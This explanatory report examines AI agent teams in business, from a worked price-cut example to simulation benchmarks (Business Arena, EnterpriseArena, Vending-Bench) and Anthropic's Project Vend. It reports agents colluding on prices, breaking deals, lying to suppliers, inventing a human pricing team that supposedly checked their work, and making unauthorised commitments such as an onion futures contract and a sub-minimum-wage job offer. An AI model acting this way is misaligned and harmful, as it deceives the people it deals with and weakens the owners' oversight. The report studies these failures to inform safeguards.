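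4. **Select** an option to recommend.
5. **Authorise** it, which only someone with the decision right can do.
6. **Commit** the company, by publishing a price, placing an order or signing.
7. **Implement** what the company has committed to, by delivering goods and paying bills.
8. **Record** what happened, who authorised it and why.

Planning covers steps 1 to 4. Authorisation follows, and by itself it changes nothing outside the company. Execution begins at step 6, when outsiders can start to rely on the decision.

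Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that their stages overlap, and the stages of real decisions do too. Even gathering information can have outside effects. If a shop emails its customers to ask whether they would buy a blender at 15% off, some will stop buying blenders and wait for the discount. A system that "only plans" may therefore need limits on whom it can ask.

### A 15% price cut

Suppose the kitchenware shop's owner asks on 1 June whether to cut the price of a blender from £80 to £68 for the month. The shop pays £56 for each blender and sells 100 a month. She has set a margin floor of 20%, so at least a fifth of the selling price must be left after paying for the product. The table gives each specialist's usual field, as Blanco lists it, and an invented answer to her question.

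| Specialist | Usual field | Answer on the price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Brand, launches, press | For. Sales should rise from 100 to 160, and revenue from £8,000 to £10,880. |
| Finance | Cash flow, financial models, fundraising | Against. The margin falls from 30% to 17.6%, which is below the floor. |
| Operations | Processes, suppliers | Against. The shop has 120 blenders and the next delivery comes on 1 July. At the new rate they run out around 23 June. |
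| Legal | Contracts, intellectual property, compliance | Against before July. A rival manufacturer paid £600 to have the shop's only blender promotion in June. |
| Strategy | Competitors, market position | For a smaller cut. Another shop now charges £70. |
| Product | Product range, priorities | For. A new model arrives in spring, so old stock will lose value. |
| Staffing | Hiring, pay, performance | No objection. The present staff can pack the extra orders. |
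| Board communications | Directors, investors | Nothing to add. The shop has no board. |

The shop has only 120 blenders, so it can't sell the 160 that marketing forecasts, though the forecast may be a sound estimate of demand. Selling 120 brings in £8,160, hardly more than before. The profit on each blender has halved from £24 to £12, so total profit falls from £2,400 to £1,440. If the shop also has to return the rival manufacturer's £600, £840 is left. None of the specialists could have worked out that figure alone, because it depends on marketing's forecast, finance's margin, operations' stock count and legal's contract. This is why a company needs a step for reconciling functions.

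The three objections also differ in who can settle them. The owner set the margin floor, so she can waive it. The stock limit can't be waived, although a faster delivery might remove it. Under the contract, she would need the rival manufacturer's agreement or have to return the money. An orchestrator that just weighed all three objections against marketing's support for the plan would miss these differences.

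A good merged answer might be to keep the price at £80 in June, raise the July delivery from 100 blenders to 120, and then cut the price to £72. The margin at £72 is 22%, which is above the floor. If the shop then sells 130 a month, it earns £2,080, which is £320 less than now. Strategy argues that the present £2,400 won't last because another shop is charging £70. Giving up £320 a month to keep customers is a trade-off that requires judgement as well as arithmetic. The orchestrator decides what to recommend to the owner, who decides what the shop will do.

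Suppose she prefers the original plan and types "go ahead with £68". That authorises the cut, but with OpenExecutive she still has to log in to the shop's website and change the price herself. Customers can buy at £68 only once she publishes the change. If she has second thoughts an hour later, after five sales, she can easily put the price back to £80. But by then she has given away £60 in discounts and probably broken the agreement with the rival manufacturer, and neither is easy to undo.

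An agent team with authority to execute would go through the same steps in a different order, because the owner would authorise a class of decisions beforehand. Under the limits suggested earlier for this shop, the agents could change any price by up to 10%. They would have to ask her about the cut to £68, but they could make the cut to £72 without asking. A cut to £72 in June would satisfy both the 10% limit and the margin floor but still break the promotion agreement. Limits on size wouldn't prevent this conflict, so the team would also need to check the contracts before publishing anything.

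As a last step, the shop needs to make its own record of the decision, with the owner's name and the objections she overruled. OpenExecutive's memory holds what the program extracted from its conversations, which may differ from what the shop did. If the owner cuts the price and doesn't mention it, the July session could open with a summary of the advice to wait, and the specialists could analyse June's sales as if the price had been £80.

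### Is advice safe because a person decides?

A person makes every decision in a system like OpenExecutive, which gives some protection against harm. Defenders usually claim that this prevents all harm, but they assume that the person judges the advice independently, and several features of the program make that less likely.

Parasuraman and colleagues warned that people using highly but not perfectly reliable automation may stop monitoring it and so miss its failures. They were concerned with operators of complex machinery, but the same reasoning applies to a shop. If the first thirty recommendations are sensible, the owner has little reason to reread her contracts before accepting the next one. Rereading them every time would also take up much of the time the program was supposed to save.

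Good advice doesn't remove this problem and may make it worse, because an adviser that is wrong half the time keeps its user alert. They also warned that people lose skills they no longer practise, so after a year of accepting recommendations the owner may be less able to spot a bad one.

Some errors are also much harder to find than others. If the answer gives the new margin as 27%, she can catch the mistake with a calculator. But suppose the orchestrator treats the price cut as a question for marketing and finance, and never consults the legal specialist. Every sentence in the answer could still be true. To find the error, she would have to remember an agreement that nobody mentioned, and she uses the program because she can't keep everything in her head.

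The wording of a single recommendation matters too. The orchestrator could write "Cut the price to £68. Demand should rise by 60%, although the margin will dip below target", or it could write "Cutting the price to £68 would reduce June's profit from £2,400 to £840". The specialists' answers support both versions, but many owners would accept one and reject the other. A single recommendation also reduces an open choice to yes or no, so the owner may never think of waiting until July and cutting by 10% if the answer doesn't mention it.

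Merging can hide disagreement as well. Blanco reports that the program never shows the user its internal structure, and presents this as part of a smooth design, which it probably is for a busy owner. But a recommendation that all the specialists support can look the same as one that three of them oppose. Dai and colleagues' "single-advisor capture" would be hard to detect here, because the owner would see a confident answer in the executive's usual voice whether it reflected one specialist's view or all eight. In a meeting with human managers, she would at least notice if one of them had stopped talking.

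Her formal responsibility doesn't solve these problems either. Blanco writes that many chief executives feel responsible for decisions that AI makes but admit that they don't really know how to supervise it. TechRadar suggests that managers may find a machine's apparent neutrality convenient when it recommends closing an office or cutting a team. A manager who already wants the cuts can keep asking the program until it recommends them, then present the result as impartial analysis.

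But a recommendation to sell at £68 does the shop no harm until someone acts on it. The owner can think it over, ask why the margin is so low, show it to her accountant or ignore it. She also knows things that aren't in any document, such as that the rival manufacturer's sales manager would happily move the promotion to August. If software publishes the price first, she can use that knowledge only to repair the damage. Advice also limits the number of mistakes a company can make, because a person has to carry out each one, whereas an agent with access to the website could misprice the whole catalogue overnight.

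This reply seems right as a comparison. Advice gives someone the chance to check a decision before it is carried out, which is a strong reason to prefer advice to immediate execution when the decision is large or irreversible. But people might not make that check. An owner who accepts every recommendation within a minute gets little more protection than one whose software acts on its own, and she may worry less because she believes she is in control.

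Much of the difference depends on what the program shows her. It could list the specialists it consulted and those it left out, print any objection in the specialist's own words, and offer at least two options with the expected profit for each. Since OpenExecutive's code is open, a company could make these changes itself. The answers would be longer and sound less like they came from a single executive. Some owners would skip the objections anyway, but they would know when the specialists disagreed.

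The owner can also test how well she checks the program's recommendations. She could ask a colleague to slip in false ones occasionally, such as a discount that breaks the margin floor, and count how many she catches before she changes a price. If she misses most of them, her approval isn't providing much protection, and the company should fix that before it connects the program to anything that can spend money.

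## Simulated companies: how well agents handle several functions at once

Before a company connects agents to anything that spends money, it can test them in a simulated business. An agent's bad purchases there lose no real money, and researchers can rerun the same year with a different model. Research teams published three detailed simulations of this kind in 2026. A single agent runs a wholesale shop in one and a consumer lender in another, while the third simulates a software company staffed entirely by agents.

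### Scoring one task at a time

TheAgentCompany, an earlier benchmark from 2024, simulates a small software firm and tests the agent on separate, everyday office tasks. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which builds on it, describes the simulated firm as having working copies of programs for project management, code, chat and shared files, with language models playing the agent's colleagues. A script checks several points in each task and gives partial credit for partly completed work.

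On AnotherWrapper's *The Agent Company*, a page that collects scores, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp leads with 52.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 follows with 43.2%. These figures probably include partial credit, so 52.4% doesn't mean the agent finished half its tasks. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Agents also lose some marks because some grading scripts reject correct answers over small differences in formatting, according to Inspect Evals' *The Agent Company*, the documentation for a version in the UK government's library of AI tests.

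Each task has its own checks, so an agent that misreads a budget loses marks only on that task. In a real firm, the wrong figure would also affect next month's orders.

### Five linked decisions

Suppose the kitchenware shop's agent has to prepare for Christmas by forecasting the demand for kettles, choosing a supplier, deciding how many to buy, setting the price and booking the adverts. If it gets each decision right 95% of the time, and a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in another more likely, the chance that it gets all five right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The agent would score 95% on a test of separate decisions, but its Christmas plan would contain a mistake almost one year in four. With twenty decisions, the chance of a plan with no mistakes falls to about 36%.

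This calculation assumes the agent never corrects its errors. If it studies the first week's sales and repairs 60% of its errors before they do damage, only 2% of its decisions stay wrong. The chance that all five end up right is then about 90%.

But a review can also spoil a good decision. For example, if rain slows sales in the first week, the agent may cut a price that was right. If the agent wrongly changes 2% of its good decisions, each decision ends up right 96.1% of the time, and all five are right about 82% of the time. These wrong changes remove more than half of the review's benefit.

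The errors may also be connected. Suppose the other four decisions are based on the forecast and are right whenever it is. All five are then right 95% of the time, instead of 77%. But in the other 5% of cases, the shop has the wrong number of kettles at the wrong price, and has paid for adverts based on the same wrong forecast.

These percentages don't measure the shop's chance of survival, because some mistakes cost far more than others. Running an advert a week early wastes a little money, while buying a roomful of kettles on credit and failing to sell them could close the business. Researchers have to let an agent run the whole firm to find out how its mistakes and corrections add up.

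### A wholesale shop with $80,000

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent $80,000 and a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses abroad. The researchers, who work at Alibaba, took the products, supplier prices and delivery times from real listings on Alibaba.com. The agent can choose among 965 offers from 831 suppliers. It also sets prices, buys adverts, answers customers, applies for permits, borrows money and sells off stock that isn't selling. Meanwhile, sixty scripted competitors change their own prices and stock.

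A run compresses a year's seasons and festivals into 30 simulated days. The agent can take any number of actions each day, including writing programs to automate its work, before it ends the day. The simulator then calculates what customers bought, advances shipments and deducts $200 in overheads plus a charge for holding stock. The score is the shop's final net worth, with unsold stock counted at 85% of its cost.

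Pan and colleagues ran 15 models ten times each. The average final net worth ranged from $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5, and 51% of all runs lost money. Only four models kept their starting capital in every run. (Alibaba's own Qwen models came ninth and twelfth, so the company doesn't seem to have built a test that favours them.)

| Model | Average final net worth | Runs that kept the $80,000 | Answered enquiries that led to a sale | Average fines |
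|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | 9 of 10 | 57% | $2,900 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | 10 of 10 | 64% | Under $100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $164,204 | 10 of 10 | 81% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $93,946 | 4 of 10 | 84% | $6,200 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $40,804 | 1 of 10 | 75% | $39,600 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $20,856 | 0 of 10 | 73% | $51,800 |

Skill in one function poorly predicted the final result. Opus 4.8 was the best model at turning enquiries into sales, but it ended six of its ten runs with less money than it started with. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the worst at this but made the most money, because it kept reinvesting its earnings and protected its margins. It wrote a program to calculate the full cost of delivering each product to each country, including freight and tariffs, and enforced a minimum margin of 15%. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 identified that costs differed by country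 but charged the same price everywhere, and it sold 98 of its 142 orders below cost.

Pan and colleagues found the same conflict between sales and margin when they tested scripted strategies instead of models. A script that set prices close to the purchase price won 573 orders but lost more than half its capital, ending with $35,697. One that kept a very high markup won 48 orders and ended with $93,806. A script that adjusted its prices to costs, competitors and sales ended with $144,069. A marketing agent with a target for orders would have chosen the first script.

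As a benchmark for good performance, Pan and colleagues used more strategies of this kind, which experts designed to play the whole game. The best ended with $436,195, more than twice the best model's average. It bought 52 different products, while the leading models bought seven or eight, and it paid no fines. No one played the game by hand, so this doesn't show that a person would beat the models. The strategies used only information available to the agents, but the team that built the market also built the strategies, which probably helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average still beat four of the six strategies the paper compares in detail.

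### When feedback helps

In some runs, an agent corrected itself. By day 19 of one run, GPT-5.5 had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock, some of which had almost stopped selling. It halted the program it had been using, sold the slow stock at a loss and stopped its adverts. It also raised prices to cover costs and made buyers pay the freight, and the shop kept trading.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did less with its feedback, even though the feedback was clearer. The simulator fines a shop for every sale without the required permit, at least $500 for the first and up to five times as much for later ones. In one run, the model received an explicit warning and noted in its reasoning that it needed a certificate, but it never applied for one. It committed 34 violations and paid $80,000 in fines, as much as its starting capital.

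Feedback can also come too soon to be very informative. Pan and colleagues tried saving the simulation partway through, continuing each saved business in three different ways and keeping the two that looked best. Qwen 3.8 Max Preview ended with $93,111 when they chose every day, about the same as the best of six ordinary runs, and $108,878 when they chose every five days. This is a single trial with one model, but a sensible explanation is that stock bought on Monday looks like a cost on Tuesday, and the agent can't tell whether the purchase was good until customers have had time to buy the stock. A manager who reviewed an agent's decisions every evening could easily reject good ones for the same reason.

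### A lender over eleven years

In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested agents over a longer period with far fewer choices. In their simulator, EnterpriseArena, an agent runs the finances of a consumer lender with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers and no debt for 132 months. The economy follows historical data through good and bad periods, with the dates disguised so that a model can't recognise a recession it has read about.

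Each month the agent can close the books, ask for funding or do nothing. Closing the books gives it accurate accounts, but it can't ask for funding in the same month. If it doesn't close them, it has to work from the bank balance, old reports and scattered records. Funding takes one to six months to arrive, so an agent that waits until cash is short may run out before the money comes. The agent receives 70% to 100% of what it asked for. Loans are easier to get than new investment but add interest payments.

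If the cash balance falls below zero in any month, the run ends with a score of zero. Otherwise, the score is five times the final year's revenue, plus the remaining cash, minus $5,000 for each time the agent used a tool to gather information. The agent can do this up to 20 times a month.

Han and colleagues tested eleven models, normally five times each, and report that 16% of runs survived to the end. That figure seems to exclude Gemini 3.1 Pro, since the other ten models survived 8 of 50 runs and Gemini's reported 50% survival rate can't come from five runs. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy worsened. Few agents had saved enough cash while funding was easy to find.

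GPT-5.4 failed because it did almost nothing. It looked around in the first month, then let 99.1% of months pass without acting until the money ran out. Qwen3.5-397B failed despite making many forecasts. It never closed the books, and it put off raising money until it was nearly broke. Most of its analysis relied on an optimistic plan from the first month that it hadn't checked against the company's records.

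The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, was a small one. It survived four runs out of five and scored $78.8 million on average, while the version more than forty times its size survived one. Han and colleagues conclude that size doesn't predict success. That may be true, but five runs each are too few to rank the two models. If the choice of model made no difference and five of the ten runs survived, a split at least this uneven would still happen by chance about one time in five.

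Two finance professionals also played the game. Both survived, with an average score of $152.2 million. They closed the books in 94% of months and asked for money rarely but early, so they had a large reserve before the recession. Judging by the reported average and spread, one borrowed about $152 million and the other nothing, so more than one approach could work.

This is a better human comparison than *Business Arena* offers because people made the decisions, but only two took part, and they may have had an advantage. Two experts with the same lengths of experience as the participants (over 8 years and over 14) had checked the simulator's accounts, including a full run. If these were the same two people, they may have known roughly when the recession would come, because the economy follows the same path every time.

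Gemini 3.1 Pro came first at running the shop but went bankrupt in half of its runs as a lender. The two simulations gave the models different tools and instructions, so part of the difference in results may come from the surrounding software. Even so, a company choosing an agent for its finances would learn little from how well the agent sold wholesale goods.

### A software company of fifteen agents

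Unlike the shop and the lender, the software company simulated in *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (Zhu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) has a team of 15 agents: a boss, managers and workers in technology, marketing and strategy. The simulation covers a year. A system called TaskWeave turns the year's goal into plans for each quarter, month and week. At each level, it divides the plan into tasks, summarises what the agents did and revises the plan.

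Before an agent starts a task, TaskWeave looks up the earlier results that the task needs. Afterwards it stores the new result, with a record of which agent produced it and what it relied on. This matters because much of a company's work depends on other work. In one simulated year, 103 other tasks relied on a single piece of keyword research for the company's search adverts, so an error in it could have spread widely.

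Zhu and colleagues tried six models, all now old, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. To measure progress, they had another model turn each plan into a checklist, then had models judge which items the agents had completed. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best performer, the agents completed 82% of the monthly items on time and 93% eventually. With GLM-4-Flash, they completed only 58% of the weekly items on time and 68% eventually, and the monthly plans were too disorganised to score. Weaker models also gave too much of the work to a few roles and little to others.

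The completion rates are less impressive than they look because the judges were told to count an item as complete if the agents had started on the goal, or if part of the work clearly contributed to it. The judges also relied on the company's own summaries and files. When Zhu and colleagues withheld important documents, the completion rate fell by about 50%. They checked a tenth of the judgements by hand, but a person applying the same rule would still pass a half-finished task.

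They also ran month-long simulations of a finance firm with 15 agents, a car manufacturer with more than 30 and a government agency with about 100. The completion rates were 82%, 88% and 86%, so the two larger organisations did no worse than the smallest. But the simulated companies have no profit figure and no customers who can refuse to buy, so a team could complete its whole marketing plan without anyone knowing whether it would have sold anything.

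The comparison with other systems doesn't answer that question either. Zhu and colleagues gave the same 26 tasks to six other multi-agent systems and counted the passages of sensitive business information in the documents those systems produced. The count is useful for making test data for privacy software, but it doesn't measure how well the agents manage. The researchers also didn't compare the team with a single agent doing the same work.

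The main simulation has no effects outside itself. In a separate test, some agents had access to databases, office software, email and Twitter, and they sent 46 emails and posted 8 promotional tweets. Zhu and colleagues describe these as effects on the external environment but don't report whether any customer or partner read them.

The table applies the four tests to the three simulations, treating an action inside a simulation as execution.

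| Simulation | Functions | Roles | Trade-offs | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Arena | Yes, from buying to compliance | No, one agent | Yes, and the final net worth reflects them | Yes |
| EnterpriseArena | Barely, since almost every choice is financial | No, one agent | Yes, mainly between good information and raising money | Yes |
| TaskWeave | Yes, across three departments | Yes, 15 or more agents | Agents adjust each other's plans, but nothing measures how well | Yes, though most of the output is documents |

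TaskWeave is the only one that could meet all four tests, but unlike the others, it doesn't measure whether the company's decisions were good.

### When profit is the only score

Profit is easy to measure, but an agent can raise it dishonestly. The clearest examples come from Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which one agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It handles stock, prices, suppliers and refunds, and some of the suppliers try to cheat it. The score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, a figure it calculated rather than measured with a human player.

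In a competitive version, several models run rival machines and can email each other. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a recent contest in which all the models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to sell for no less than $2.15, then immediately undercut them by dropping its own price to $2.14.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 of these agreements across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds. It identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Opus 5 finished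 with the highest average balance, $11,182.

Earlier models behaved similarly. Claude World, a site that covers Anthropic's models, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount from a supplier by falsely claiming to buy from no one else. It also talked three rival models into fixing the price of standard items at $2.50. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote and was the only one of three competing models to start price collusion. The model also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. It paid no fines in *Business Arena*, where breaking the permit rules cost money.

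The instructions probably explain some of this behaviour. *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's work for Anthropic, quotes a prompt from the competitive version that includes a threat to shut down the agents that make less money. Few companies would write such a prompt, but many set demanding profit targets and promise consequences for missing them.

Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*. However, when it turned down a price agreement, it reasoned that collusion was risky and "probably against the rules". An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons for refusing. An agent that behaves well because it expects punishment may stop when it believes no one is checking.

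Spending limits would do little to prevent this. The kitchenware shop's limits on orders and price changes wouldn't stop a false quote, which costs nothing to send. Two shops could also agree on a higher price and reach it in steps small enough to stay within their limits. The owner would need to forbid the conduct itself and have someone read the agents' messages.

### What the simulations leave out

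A simulated year ends on a known date, so an agent can cheat a supplier in the last week and never need that supplier again. A real shop would still have to order stock in January. The score may therefore reward behaviour that would ruin a business a year later. Pan and colleagues reduce one form of this problem by marking down unsold stock, but the score doesn't count the future value of a good reputation.

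The agents also have an easier time with software than they would in a real shop. Pan and colleagues point out that *Business Arena* tests an agent's decisions, not whether it can update a live website or manage a real inbox. Han and colleagues say that their random variations don't capture extreme events or irrational people, and that a real finance chief works with a board and department heads who may disagree.

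Other simplifications make the job harder. A real finance chief can close the books and talk to investors in the same month, and might arrange an overdraft before the company runs out of cash. Some of the agents that went bankrupt in EnterpriseArena might have survived with ordinary help from an accounts department.

The agents may behave differently with real customers. In its reasoning, Opus 4.8 sometimes identified its setting as a simulation, and Andon Labs suggests that a model can excuse bad behaviour by reasoning that no real people are affected. If so, it might be more honest in a real shop. But its reasoning also covered punishments the simulation might contain, so some of its good behaviour may have come from being tested.

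All these results come from models released before September 2026, and the lender and software company used older models than the shop did. Current models may well earn more, but higher earnings wouldn't show that they are honest. Opus 5 earned the most in its contest and also broke the most agreements.

Real businesses also involve physical work that simulated agents don't have to arrange. By August 2025, agents were managing seven real vending machines in company offices, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025*. They chose the stock, set the prices and took customer requests over Slack. When a machine was empty, they had to ask a person to fill it, and Andon Labs could charge the agents for this help.

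## Project Vend: adding a chief executive agent to a shop

Andon Labs set up one of its shops in Anthropic's San Francisco office. A single AI agent ran it at first and lost money. The two companies then gave that agent an AI manager and an AI colleague, so Project Vend is an example of a small real business moving from one agent to a team.

### One shopkeeper

Anthropic's June 2025 report *Project Vend* covers about a month of trading. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The shopkeeper agent, which Anthropic called Claudius, ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could set prices, deal with customers on Slack, search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs restocked the shop for a fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

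Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, that they built the first version in about three days, mostly from the code for Vending-Bench. They expected Claudius to study which snacks sold and try new ones. Instead, employees asked it for odd things on Slack, and it found them.

One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others followed. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without looking up their cost. The shop's steepest loss came when it bought many of them to sell for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. After one said that employees made up 99% of its customers, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

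Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to say yes. The company also thought Claudius lacked tools that any shopkeeper would need. It tried to address both problems in the second phase.

### Three agents

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the follow-up report from December, describes a team of three agents. Claudius continued to handle food and drink, and a new agent, Clothius, made custom merchandise such as T-shirts and hats. A chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, supervised both.

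| Agent | Tools | Powers | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudius, shopkeeper | Customer database, stock list that shows what each item cost, web browser, payment links, feedback forms, reminders | Finds suppliers, quotes prices, serves customers; asks Seymour for exceptions | Seymour |
| Clothius, merchandise maker | Design tools that place an image on a product | Designs custom products and arranges their production | Seymour |
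| Seymour Cash, chief executive | A tool for setting targets, and a Slack channel shared with Claudius | Sets targets; approves or refuses lenient treatment of customers | The people running the project |

Clothius's reporting line comes from Anthropic's diagram of the team, as described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic still withheld access to a payment interface from Claudius so that it would have to go through a person before buying anything.

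In the second phase, several branches of Claudius ran in parallel, each following its own conversation. The founders told Latent Space that the original version had to jump between perhaps ten Slack conversations at once, each about a different order, and that customers got poor service as a result. The branches shared some memory, so customers still felt they were talking to a single shopkeeper.

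Claudius didn't put money first, so the founders added a chief executive, Seymour, to catch its mistakes with money. They prompted Seymour to prioritize profit above everything else, and it could set Claudius targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. In one message, Seymour set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, banned prices with a margin below 50% and required its own approval for every financial decision. The same message made a small arithmetic error. It gave revenue so far as $2,649.20 and the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low.

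### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After Seymour was added, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

A refund usually costs more than a discount, so giving fewer discounts and more refunds could have left the shop worse off. Suppose a shop sells everything for $10. In a normal month it gives 100 discounts of $2 and ten full refunds, at a cost of $300. A new manager cuts the discounts to 20 but lets the refunds rise to 30, which raises the cost to $340. Anyone who watched only the discounts would think the manager was doing well. Anthropic reports proportions rather than amounts, so the real change could have either saved or lost the shop money, but it says the shop may have started to make money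 despite its chief executive.

The shop did start to make money, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The Decoder, reading Anthropic's chart, dates the steady weekly profits from October 2025. By then the business had two machines in San Francisco and had opened in New York and London. As recently as late August, Andon Labs had written that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in to help.

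No one can tell how much of the improvement came from having a team, because Anthropic and Andon Labs also moved Claudius from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5, rewrote its instructions, and gave it better tools. They adjusted the set-up throughout, without clearly separating the phases. Anthropic's employees, who were the customers, also grew tired of haggling. To measure Seymour's effect, the companies would have needed two similar shops with the same model, tools and procedures, and a chief executive in only one.

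Anthropic gives much of the credit for the improvement to required procedures. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions told it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic. The new stock list also helped, since Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, and payment links let it collect the money before it ordered.

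Anthropic also thinks Clothius was a success, partly because the two shop agents had clearly separate jobs and Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. The best-selling custom product was a branded stress ball, with a margin of over 40%. Even some tungsten cubes became profitable, which was much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser to engrave them in-house. Hats with the shop's name on them sold at a loss of about 50%, according to The Decoder, so Seymour's minimum margin evidently didn't cover every product.

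### A manager with the same blind spots

Anthropic is much less sure that pressure from Seymour, the chief executive agent, helped. It found that Seymour had many of the same weaknesses as Claudius, which it thinks makes sense because both agents ran on the same model.

The founders told Latent Space that Seymour would begin by insisting on the margin. Claudius would reply that this customer was in a difficult situation and ought to get a discount. Seymour would agree to make an exception, and after some more messages the two agents would hold the same opinion. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, suspects that both were still basically helpful assistants, even though the prompt pushed Seymour hard towards profit. As they talked, their own messages filled the context window and crowded out information about the shop.

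Some mornings, staff found that the agents had spent hours of the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually stopped most of these conversations with firmer prompts. Andon Labs reports a similar case at a shop it doesn't name, where customers wanted refunds that staff had to process by hand. When the staff were slow to respond, the chief executive agent filled its notes with warnings in capital letters about a "nuclear" payment crisis and created many pointless tasks.

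Even a fairly competent manager can be almost useless as a check if it has the same weaknesses as its staff. Suppose Claudius makes 1,000 pricing decisions and gets 100 of them wrong, and a manager reviews them all. If the manager misses 10% of the errors, for reasons unrelated to why Claudius made them, ten get through and the error rate falls from 10% to 1%. If the manager shares all of Claudius's blind spots, it approves all 100 errors and the rate stays at 10%. The remaining error rate is the worker's error rate multiplied by the share of those errors that the manager misses.

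Both checkers might get 90% of prices right if they set prices themselves, so a company that tested them separately from Claudius could think they were equally good. To tell them apart, it would have to test them on mistakes its own agent had made.

Most real pairs probably fall in between. If half of Claudius's errors come from shared blind spots, the checker misses all 50 of them and five of the others, which leaves 55 errors, or 5.5%. A second checker built on the same model could catch most of those five but none of the 50. More layers of management would therefore remove very few errors, although each new manager would cost as much to run as the first.

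Project Vend can't show where Seymour fell in this range. Seymour refused over a hundred requests, so it didn't share all of Claudius's weaknesses. The obvious comparison would have been a chief executive built on a different model, but Anthropic doesn't report trying one. The shared model may also be only part of the explanation. In the founders' account, Seymour often gave way after Claudius told it about a customer's circumstances, and a manager built on another model would have been told the same things.

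Switching to another developer's model might not have helped much in 2025. By August, Andon Labs had used six models from more than one developer and found all of its agents "very sycophantic". A checker that runs on a different model can still share the manager's weakness because their developers trained them for similar work. A simple rule in the shop's software that blocks any sale below cost would fail for different reasons, such as stopping Claudius from clearing sandwiches that go off tomorrow, so it would be a useful addition to a manager who can be persuaded to make bad deals. Prompting the manager even harder for profit is also risky, given the price-fixing in Vending-Bench.

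A company would also need to confirm that a check exists. When someone from Andon Labs asked one of the company's agents who made sure its prices were fair, the agent made up a pricing team of four, said at least two of them reviewed every change, and supplied four names when asked for them.

### Promises nobody had authorised

The agents at Anthropic needed a person to make purchases, but they could still commit the shop by making a promise. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour responded enthusiastically and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, a price from the middle of a range of estimates, before it had any exact quotes. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January. If the price had risen above $0.65, the shop would pay him the difference, and if it had fallen, he would pay the shop. At $1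 a pound, the shop would have owed him $140.

Another employee happened to be reading the conversation and knew about the Onion Futures Act, an obscure American law from 1958 that bans this kind of contract. The employee told the agents, and Seymour cancelled the plan. Neither agent had seen a problem, and the check on purchases would probably not have caught it either, because the shop wasn't going to buy any onions.

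The job offer was a similar case. When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, Claudius offered to message the thieves, though it did not know who they were. It then asked the employee to become its security officer and began negotiating a wage of $10 an hour, well below California's minimum. Someone else pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone, and Claudius answered that the offer would have needed the chief executive's approval anyway. Seymour said yes so often that its approval would have been a weak safeguard.

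Store credit can create a much larger debt. At one of Andon Labs' shops, an agent held a "happy hour" and sold a customer $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After a customer questioned the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the happy-hour orders. The shop hadn't paid a supplier, so a limit on its purchases wouldn't have applied.

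Andon Labs had a better safeguard for email, which a person reviewed before it went out. When an agent wrote to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms, on the assumption that a customer had a million dollars to spend on them, the reviewer stopped the email. Slack messages to customers seem to have had no such review. Reviewing all of them would have slowed down routine conversations, but the shop could have reviewed only those that offered credit, employment or a contract.

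Claudius also made a mistake about who was in charge. It held a vote among Anthropic's staff to choose a name for the new chief executive. According to Anthropic, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague claimed without evidence that their whole part of the company had voted for it. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius treated the vote as an election for chief executive and announced that Mihir had won. The people running the project had to take back control and give the post to Seymour.

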